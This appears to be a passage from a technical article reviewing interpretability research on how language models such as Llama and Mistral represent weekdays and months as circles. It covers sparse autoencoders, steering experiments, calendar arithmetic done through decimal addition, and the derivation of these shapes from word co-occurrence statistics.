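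This shows that the plane contains almost everything about the starting day that the models need for the task. It is less clear that the circle matters, because the probe was trained to produce one. With five weights for each output, the probe has nearly enough freedom to put seven days anywhere. The twelve months are a stricter test, and Engels and colleagues also ran a test for days that avoids the problem. In layer 8 of Mistral, they used the plane they had found by grouping the autoencoder's directions. They hadn't chosen that plane to put the days in order, and a linear probe confined to two dimensions can't rearrange them.

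The autoencoder's plane did nearly as well as the ordinary probe, with an average score difference of −2.01 compared with −2.58. It also worked better at other layers. When Engels and colleagues applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6, the difference was −2.32 for the autoencoder's plane and 0.03 for the ordinary probe, which no longer made the model prefer the new answer. The ordinary probe had probably fitted details specific to layer 8, while the autoencoder had found something that persists across layers.

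Engels and colleagues next tried points that normal prompts wouldn't produce. In layer 5 of Mistral, they moved the activation to 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the radius of the circle, and recorded the model's answer. They concluded that Mistral represents the starting day by the angle. This counts against a code that depends on distance, but their interventions can't show whether the model treats the angle as a single quantity, because a seven-way linear classifier would also divide the plane into seven wedges, with the same answer at every distance within a wedge.

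Engels and colleagues found another circle for the answer. At the token just before the model replies, the main principal components showed no circle. The researchers then used regression to subtract everything that the starting day alone or the duration alone could explain. In layer 25 of Mistral, what remained formed a very clear circle, arranged by the correct answer. So a circle can be hard to see in an ordinary plot when the same token also stores other information. The researchers suggested that the model might calculate the answer with trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do, but they didn't test this.

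### Between the days

The activations for the days mostly formed seven clusters with gaps between them. If the circle represents time, points in the gaps should represent times between one day and the next. Olah suggested testing this with the phrase "midnight on Tuesday". If its activation fell between the Tuesday and Wednesday clusters, that would be a reason to treat the days as one continuous feature instead of several features that occur together.

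Engels and colleagues ran a similar test with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the very early version of each day was closer to the day before, and the very late version was closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. This was a real test, since the shifts could have gone in the wrong direction. But Engels and colleagues only plotted the shifts and did not check whether they affected the model's output. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim later found in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) that such shifts were small and that moving along the circle had almost no effect on the time of day the model predicted.

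### How sparse autoencoders break up a circle

Engels and colleagues found the circles by combining directions that the autoencoder had learned separately. An autoencoder can only add directions, so to reconstruct a circle from two directions that span its plane, it would also need a constant to shift the centre. Both directions would usually have to be active at once, and training penalises active directions. When the days form seven tight clusters, learning one direction for each day incurs a smaller penalty because only one has to be active at a time. A researcher who looked at those directions individually would see seven one-dimensional features rather than a circle.

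If the points fill the whole circle, an autoencoder can keep improving by adding directions. Suppose it has n evenly spaced directions and uses only the nearest one for each point. The largest error, as a fraction of the radius, is

$$\sin(\pi/n).$$

This error is 0.71 with four directions, 0.38 with eight and 0.13 with 24, and it never reaches zero. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that if an autoencoder can't activate as many directions at once as the feature has dimensions, the number of directions it needs grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

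Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 directions on points from a circle. Each direction became active on its own arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of directions. They worried that autoencoders might use up their directions on a few common shapes and miss rarer features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features, because most of the other directions were used on a single shape. However, when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders soon stopped adding directions. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, so the problem may be less serious in real models. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether it occurs in them.

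Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) name the different outcomes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a concept's activations lie.

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of directions spans the space containing the manifold, and the same group reconstructs every point on it. A circle needs two, although one number is enough to give a position on it.
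- **Shattering:** each direction covers its own section of the manifold, and few are active together.
- **Dilution:** many directions cover overlapping sections, and no small group is enough.

To test these ideas, they created artificial activations by adding four shapes at a time from a set of 48 that included circles, spheres and spirals. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when they used about four directions per activation. With fewer directions, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

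Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many directions each needed to reconstruct concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures. All five autoencoders needed far more directions than the number of dimensions the concept occupied, which indicates dilution. For days of the week, individual directions responded most strongly to particular days. For years, some directions responded to the decade and others to the final digit, with the final-digit directions becoming active every ten years.

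These results may help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few multidimensional features. They grouped directions that point in similar ways, but two directions that capture a circle may be nearly perpendicular, and directions that cover different parts of it may also point in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues instead measured which directions tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for the influence of all the others. In a comparison using three directions each for days, colours and temperatures, only this method clearly separated the three concepts. The comparison used just nine directions, all chosen because the researchers already knew what they represented. But without being given labels, the method also found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

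Bhalla and colleagues also use manifolds to explain several known problems with autoencoders. One is that two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different directions. If both cover the same curve, they can divide it up in many equally good ways. If this explanation is right, the autoencoders should agree much more when researchers compare how they describe positions on one manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found that they did, although autoencoders that reconstruct the same activations well will inevitably agree to some extent.

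They also suggest that steering a model with a single direction often works badly because it pushes the activation off the manifold. One could test this by steering from Monday to Tuesday with one autoencoder direction, then with the whole group of day directions, keeping the changes the same size. If the group worked no better, the manifold would not explain the failure.

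## Later experiments on what the weekday and month circles do

When Engels and colleagues moved an activation from one day to another on the weekday circle, the model's answer changed to match. Their experiments left open whether the model computes its answer by moving around the circle, and whether the points between two days represent anything. Three studies from 2026 addressed these questions, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Their results support a narrower version of the circle hypothesis.

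### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two ways of changing a model's answer from one day to another. They moved the activation either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the activations for all seven days. They asked Llama questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token of the question, which reflects the answer Llama is about to give. Engels and colleagues had instead changed the activation at the token for the starting day.

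They built the curve in three steps:

1. Reduce the activations to their 64 main principal components.
2. Average the activations for all the questions with the same correct answer, which gives one point for each day.
3. Join the seven points with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through every point.

The points were ordered by their angles in the first two components, so the calendar order came from the activations, not the labels.

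They then fitted a second curve to Llama's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the distance between two outputs p and q as

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \right\rVert .$$

The seven average outputs formed a rough circle because Llama gave a little probability to the neighbouring days. If it had given all its probability to a single day each time, any two days would have been exactly 1 apart and the outputs would have formed no particular loop.

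| | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distances along the output curve: | | |
| distances along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| straight-line distances between activations | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Departure from normal outputs: | | |
| steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 |

The correlations are less informative than they look, because distances along any two loops that pass through the same days in the same order tend to agree. The straight-line figures are more surprising, because on a perfect circle straight-line distance has a correlation of about 0.98 with distance along the circle. The figure of 0.89 therefore suggests that the weekday curve at layer 28 isn't a flat circle, and the month curve seems to be further from one.

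The lower half of the table comes from the steering experiment. For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. At each step they found the nearest point q on the output curve and calculated

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

This is zero when the output p lies on the curve, and they added it up over all the steps.

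Along the curved route from Monday to Thursday, probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight route, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. A similar effect should occur on any circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday on a perfect circle passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, and only 29% of its length is closest in angle to Tuesday or Wednesday, compared with two-thirds of the route around the edge.

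Some of the match between the two geometries is expected. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so if replacing the activation works at all, Llama should answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" on the way to Thursday. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, is therefore only partly right to call the match striking on the grounds that the geometries need not have aligned. The outputs between the averages are more informative. A useful control would draw the curve through the seven averages in a scrambled order and test whether the outputs stay just as close to normal ones.

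The comparison with straight-line steering also changed both the path and how much of the activation was replaced. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the activation from the original question, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages. Some of the strange outputs on the straight route could therefore come from losing what the original activation contained outside those 64 components.

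In a further experiment that doesn't depend on that comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues picked a route along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The path they found was fairly close to the activation curve, although the search could have found an unrelated path with the same effect. Its R² was 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines. The method also worked for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which lie on open curves, although the path for ages fitted less well, with an R² of 0.47.

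All of these interventions act on an answer Llama has already computed. Wurgaft and colleagues list this as a limitation because the most interesting kind of control would change the intermediate steps of a calculation.

### Six plus August is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the steering study, examined how Llama calculates answers to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August's point halfway around the circle of months, a method that would resemble how small networks trained only on modular addition use circles.

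Llama's mistakes are consistent with this. Rotating by four months should be equally easy from January and from November. But when the researchers asked about one to twelve months ahead, Llama answered every question correctly if the answer fell in the same calendar year, and only about two-thirds of the questions that went past December. When they extended the range to 24 months, its accuracy on questions that went past December was 55%. This evidence is only suggestive, because questions that pass December also involve larger numbers on average.

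To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in activation space that carry one variable of a proposed algorithm. Let h be the activation for one question and h′ the activation for another. The method replaces h with

$$h + R\left(R^{\top}h' - R^{\top}h\right),$$

where the columns of R are a small number of perpendicular directions. This swaps in the part of h′ that lies along those directions and leaves the rest of h alone. Training adjusts R, without changing Llama, until the swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. For instance, if R carries the starting month, swapping from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October. The share of swaps that have the predicted effect is the interchange intervention accuracy.

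The searches at the last token pointed to the MLP in layer 18. The MLP is the block of neurons in each layer that processes each token separately. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs of questions, with 8 directions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other tasks.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
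| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The accuracy of swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points immediately after the MLP, as one would expect if the MLP combines the two inputs into a result. The weekday figures are somewhat inflated, however, because the test pairs mostly reused questions from the training pairs. Llama answered only about 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, and the researchers drew both sets of pairs from those 70.

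### Swapping sums and calendar questions

Copying activations between tasks is a harder test because the researchers trained each set of directions on only one task. If Llama answers calendar questions by ordinary addition, copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should work, and so should the reverse.

Swaps worked in both directions, though not every time. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of a sum into a calendar question at layer 18, Llama gave the predicted month, weekday or hour in at least 40% of cases. For months, it did about as well as on normal questions with sums in the same range. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should make Llama output 14. Swaps from month questions never made Llama name a month. They gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high,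 such as 114. The researchers suggest that these high answers occur because calendar questions never require Llama to represent the hundreds digit.

The sums 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, but they produced different numbers when copied into another sum. Even when Llama had answered a question about months incorrectly, the swap revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, Llama often had the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it to June.

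The calculation does involve circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers and not months. Earlier studies had found that language models store a number n as its position on several circles at once,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The position on each circle depends only on the remainder when n is divided by T:

| Sum | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | Months (T = 12) |
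|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

The number 14 is in the same place as 2 on the circle of months and as 4 on the circles with periods of 5 and 10. Llama needs a circle with a longer period to distinguish 14 from 4.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to find these decimal circles in ordinary sums, then used the same probes to change the sum in calendar questions. On average, the answers moved to the intended month, day or hour. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the method largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

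### The shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons that perform the addition. Each neuron in the layer 18 MLP adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation. The researchers projected each neuron's vector onto the directions that carry the answer and kept the neurons for which the projection was more than 0.4 times as long as the vector, a threshold they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons for ordinary sums, about 0.2% of those in the MLP. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

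Switching off the 28 neurons damaged every task, while switching off all the others in that MLP did much less harm:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
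| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

The neurons fall into groups. Each group's response to the sum repeats with one of the six periods, and the group writes to the circle with that period. For instance, two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, Llama shifted probability from the correct month to the months next to it. With all 28 neurons removed, calendar accuracy was still well above chance, so they are not Llama's only way of reaching an answer.

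The account is weakest for weekdays, because it isn't clear which number Llama gives to each day. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into sums, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. They then assumed the same shift for swaps in the other direction, and it predicted those results reasonably well, which is modest evidence for the shift. But in the steering experiment with decimal circles, they got the most consistent results by numbering the days from Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They acknowledge that this is messy and say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

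Their results also come from one model and one type of question. They didn't test questions that require counting backwards, or work out how Llama turns 14 into February.

### A failed circular probe at layer 18

Feucht and colleagues repeated the circular probes of Engels and colleagues, which predict the cosine and sine of a point's angle on the weekday or month circle. The probes detected the circle at the starting day or month throughout the network. At the last token, they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the swaps had shown that information about the answer was already there at layer 18.

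The swaps suggest that this linear probe failed because it targeted the wrong variable, much as in Othello. This is a simpler explanation than a nonlinear code, which someone could have proposed after seeing the probe fail. At layer 18 Llama represents the sum, 14, and linear probes can find the sum's position on the decimal circles, but the model doesn't yet represent its position on a circle of twelve months. The failed probe would be fairly weak evidence by itself that the month circle is absent, since it used only the top five principal components and could have missed a circle in the others. Engels and colleagues had found a circle for the answer in Mistral only after subtracting what the starting day and the duration could explain.

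Base-10 addition is compatible with their interventions, which took place earlier and at a different token. The stages in Llama-3.1-8B fit together as follows:

| Layers | Token | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 15–17 | Starting day | Changing the day here changes the answer |
| 15 | Last token | The number to add arrives |
| 18 | Last token | The MLP adds the two numbers, and probes find no weekday or month circle |
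| 22–25 | Last token | A circle for the answer appears |
| 28 | Last token | Steering along the curve changes the answer |

Moving the point for Monday to the point for Friday has the same effect as replacing Monday with Friday in the question. The later layers then process Friday as they normally would. The answer would change in the same way whether those layers rotated the point around the circle or converted the day to a number and added two, so these interventions couldn't distinguish the two methods.

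A model can have a circle of months without calculating with it, because the circle need not have developed for arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace it to how often the names of months occur together in text.

### Steps between the days

Researchers often assume that if a curve fits the activations for a concept, every point on the curve represents some value of that concept. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, for example, might mean midnight or "either Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues tested this. They fitted the same kind of closed curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, but mostly steered layer 2 activations at the weekday itself, in neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

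As Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the curve at a constant speed, Llama's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a small change to the activation at layer 2 changes the activation at layer 28. Earlier studies had found that normal activations often lie in regions of low sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues found seven such regions, one centred on each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel.

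The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change:

| Sensitivity between the days, relative to at the days | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Changes in all directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large in Llama and Mistral for changes along the curve. For all directions combined, it is small in both models and absent in GPT-2 XL, so the evidence for spokes is much weaker in GPT-2 XL.

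The output could change in steps simply because the language has seven names for days and none for the points between them. This is less of a problem for the neutral sentences, because the names of days had only about 2% of the next-token probability where the researchers measured the output, compared with 74% for arithmetic questions. When they removed the names from the output, the effect shrank but the sevenfold pattern remained. Layer 2 could still store a continuous position that later layers sort into seven categories. Testing this requires finding out whether any normal input produces an activation between two days.

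### Clock times, uncertainty and ordinary text

Time of day is the most obvious thing that positions between days on the circle could represent, and Engels and colleagues had seen phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues used prompts that gave an exact time and day, "It was {time} on {day}." The activations shifted in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

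They then tested whether Llama uses these shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards the next or previous day and recorded the hour Llama predicted. If the circle represented continuous time, moving halfway could change the time by as much as twelve hours. The actual moves changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Random moves of the same length changed it by less than 0.03 hours.

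Llama does represent the time of day, but mostly in another direction. The main direction for clock time was at 88° to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. The researchers took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that ran along the curve, and steered with what was left. A change of the same length as before moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is good evidence that the method could have detected an effect along the curve if there had been one. A linear probe for the hour that read only the weekday plane would do badly because the information is elsewhere.

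Gupta and colleagues next looked for uncertainty between two days, using prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." When the prompts were evenly balanced, the activations stayed close to the spoke of one day or the other but moved towards the centre. Their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than for prompts that committed to one day, while their angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. If points between the days represented uncertainty, these activations should have been partway around the curve. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern. It was clearest for days two or three apart, since the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to separate the activations cleanly.

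Finally, they searched for other meanings that might fill the gaps, using 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in the name of a day. At first the gaps looked full, because activations for the same day were spread over a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, which is large when neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven from each one. If the preceding text moves all seven days in the same direction, subtracting the average removes the effect. If it rotates them around the circle, as "late at night" might, their average stays at the centre and the rotation remains visible. After the subtraction, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven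 separate clusters, which showed that the preceding text had mostly moved the whole circle without rotating it.

### Why Wurgaft's curves were smooth

These steps appear to conflict with the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found in the same model. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to where each study steered. The smooth transitions came from steering at layer 28, where so few layers remain before the output that a gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change in the probabilities. The steps came from steering at layer 2, after which the later layers can amplify some differences and suppress others.

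They checked this with Wurgaft's arithmetic questions. Steering at the last token in layer 28 gave a smooth transition, and steering at the starting day in layer 2 gave a stepwise one. This comparison changed both the token and the layer, but with the neutral sentences, the contrast between the days and the gaps also grew steadily as they measured the effect of layer 2 steering at later layers.

Both findings can therefore be correct. The curve at layer 28 is a good way to shift Llama's answer gradually from one day to the next. But an output that splits probability between Monday and Tuesday doesn't show that Llama represents anything between the two days.

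Gupta and colleagues say they don't know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether such regions reliably indicate normal activations. The high sensitivity between days could also be specific to the curve they fitted, although that would still be a problem for anyone who steers along it. The results for clock times and ordinary text don't depend on sensitivity, so they are stronger evidence.

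### Which predictions survived

The prediction about order held for every curve Gupta and colleagues fitted. The shortest closed route through the seven average activations always followed the calendar, which has a 1 in 360 chance of happening for a single curve if the points are random. The claim that the plane identifies the day also held. They could tell the seven days apart with near-perfect accuracy in excerpts they had not used to find the weekday subspace.

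The hypothesis also implied that moving a point towards the centre should not turn it into another day. The results for uncertain prompts fit this and suggest that distance from the centre partly reflects how clearly the text specifies a day.

The idea that models answer calendar questions by rotating around the weekday or month circle did not hold for Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues had only suggested that models might calculate with trigonometry, and their hypothesis didn't depend on this suggestion. They studied Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which could use a different method from Llama-3.1-8B.

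The idea that the weekday circle is a continuous scale of time failed more broadly, since clock times, ordinary text and uncertainty all failed to fill the gaps between the days. But the original explanation of why the one-output probe failed doesn't depend on the gaps meaning anything, because seven separate points in a circle cause the same errors on Sunday and Monday as a continuous ring would.

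Continuity may still hold for concepts that are themselves continuous. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and similar cases to future work, but Wurgaft and colleagues report one suggestive example. They trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, then fitted a curve through its activations at different car positions. Steering along the curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill. Steering in a straight line between the same two positions produced a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to the end position.

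## Predicting circles from the statistics of text

Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but doesn't answer calendar questions by rotating around it, so the circle probably has some other origin. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from how often words appear near each other in the text that language models learn from. Engels and colleagues had already published their plots, but the derivation doesn't need them. It also makes predictions about other sequences and about linear probes.

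### From word counts to word vectors

The derivation applies to word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words occur close together. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j near each other. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between the two words as

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

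The association between two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately fits its vectors so that the inner product of any two is as close as possible to the association between their words.

These word vectors come from the eigenvectors of the table M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by M only scales it by a factor called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives word i one coordinate, which is the i-th number in the list times the square root of the eigenvalue. The words therefore differ most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

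Suppose the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February are as closely associated as November and December. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines.

### Four seasons by hand

A table for the four seasons is small enough to check. Let each season have an association of 1.0 with itself, 0.6 with its neighbours and 0.4 with the opposite season (these numbers are invented):

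| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Spring | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Autumn | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is a cosine sampled four times in one cycle. Multiplying it by winter's row gives 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Summer's row gives 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the rows for spring and autumn each give 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The result is 0.6 times the list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.6. The matching sine, (0, 1, 0, −1), has the same eigenvalue.

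There are two more eigenvectors. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2.6, but it is the same for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. The alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.2. Scaling each list to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the word vectors:

| Season | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.55 | 0 | 0.22 |
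| Spring | 0 | 0.55 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.55 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates put the seasons in order around a circle. The third raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers have found the same shape for the months and call it a Pringle, after the crisp.

The circle comes first only if neighbouring seasons are more closely associated than opposite ones. Writers often contrast summer with winter, so the opposite seasons could easily have been the more closely associated. If we swap the 0.6 and the 0.4, the circle's eigenvalue falls to 0.4 and the alternating pattern's rises to 0.8. The main direction would then put winter and summer together at one end and spring and autumn at the other. We could work out which pattern to expect from the word counts alone, before training a model.

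### Months, years and probe errors

In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows. From this, Karkada and colleagues derive the size of each wave as well as its frequency. For closely spaced points, the wave with n cycles per year has amplitude

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \pi^2n^2\sigma^2}},$$

where a larger σ means that the association fades more slowly. Slow waves are the largest, so a plot of the two main components shows a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions. The researchers estimated σ from the word counts and then used it to predict the vectors. This resembles Worrall's example of measuring a wavelength with two slits and using it to predict the pattern from one.

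Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. Over the chosen period, the first component completes between half a cycle and one cycle, and the second completes between one and one and a half cycles. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. The curve for the first two components is an open loop.

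The theory also predicts how well a linear probe can recover a word's position in its sequence. A weighted sum of the components is a sum of waves, and adding faster waves brings it closer to a straight line. For L evenly spaced words on a loop, where L is odd, the best probe that can use the R slowest frequencies leaves this fraction of the variance unexplained:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{6}{L^2 - 1}\sum_{n=R+1}^{(L-1)/2}\frac{1}{\sin^2(\pi n/L)}.$$

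Each frequency takes up two components. For the seven days of the week, the formula gives:

| Components available | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 2 | 66% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 6 | 100% |

The first row is for the one-output probe that misplaced Sunday and Monday on the weekday circle. If the faster waves are also present, a probe with access to the whole activation should do much better. A researcher who attributes such a probe's failure to a circle therefore has to show that those waves are missing or too weak to detect.

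For long sequences, the unexplained variance falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of components, or faster. Karkada and colleagues tested this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 of the years at a time. The error on those 60 years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years peaked when the number of components reached 60, as often happens when a model has as many weights as examples. A penalty on large weights removed the peak. The result held for years even though the proof covers only sequences that wrap around.

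### How well the predictions match

Karkada and colleagues built the word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. The vectors for the months formed the predicted circle, and those for the years formed the predicted open loop. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the vectors for the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves. However, they computed the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M, so the match mainly confirms that real word counts are close to symmetric.

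The exceptions also fit the explanation. "May" is also a verb, which gives it unusual neighbours and moves it off the circle, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the components. The curve for years has kinks at the years of the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses far more than other years. The theory is less accurate about the overall size of the shapes, because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

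Gemma 2 2B is a better test, because nobody built its activations from M. Given prompts such as "The month of the year is January", its activations formed similar shapes for months and years, although the comparison is mostly visual. The word "May" by itself stayed off the circle in every layer, but in the full sentence it moved into place on the circle over successive layers, which a theory of fixed word vectors can't explain.

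Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the match for the months of the year in a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in their association. The average cosine between predicted and actual month vectors was 0.96 over the first four components, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

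Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. An earlier study had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. If the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them, the activations should also contain finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of the faster waves on a circle. They found these patterns in the predicted order in five of the seven models from the earlier study. This result is closer to an advance prediction than the month circle is, because the earlier study had reported only the sphere.

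### Removing the associations between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle came only from months appearing near each other. They set every association between two months to zero, as though the months occurred together no more often than chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the removed associations.

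This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. The time of year affects so much of the vocabulary that changing the few entries for pairs of months hardly affects the main eigenvectors. To check this, the researchers built a small table from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no associations between months. The circle returned in the right order, but it did not return when they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen".

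The test with seasonal words involves slightly circular reasoning, because the researchers chose those words partly by how closely their associations followed the calendar. The test with the full vocabulary doesn't have this problem, and it also shows that filtering out sentences that mention two months would probably not stop a model from learning the circle.

### A circle made from one-dimensional features

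Engels and colleagues treated the month circle as a single two-dimensional feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) produced a similar circle from twelve one-dimensional features.

They divided Wikipedia text into chunks and represented each chunk as a list x of 10,000 ones and zeros, showing which common words it contained. They then trained a small network to compress the list to m numbers and reconstruct it:

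$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each word has its own column of W, which the network adds to the compressed vector whenever the word is present, so every feature is a single direction. With m = 1,000, the directions for the twelve months still formed an ordered circle in their two main components.

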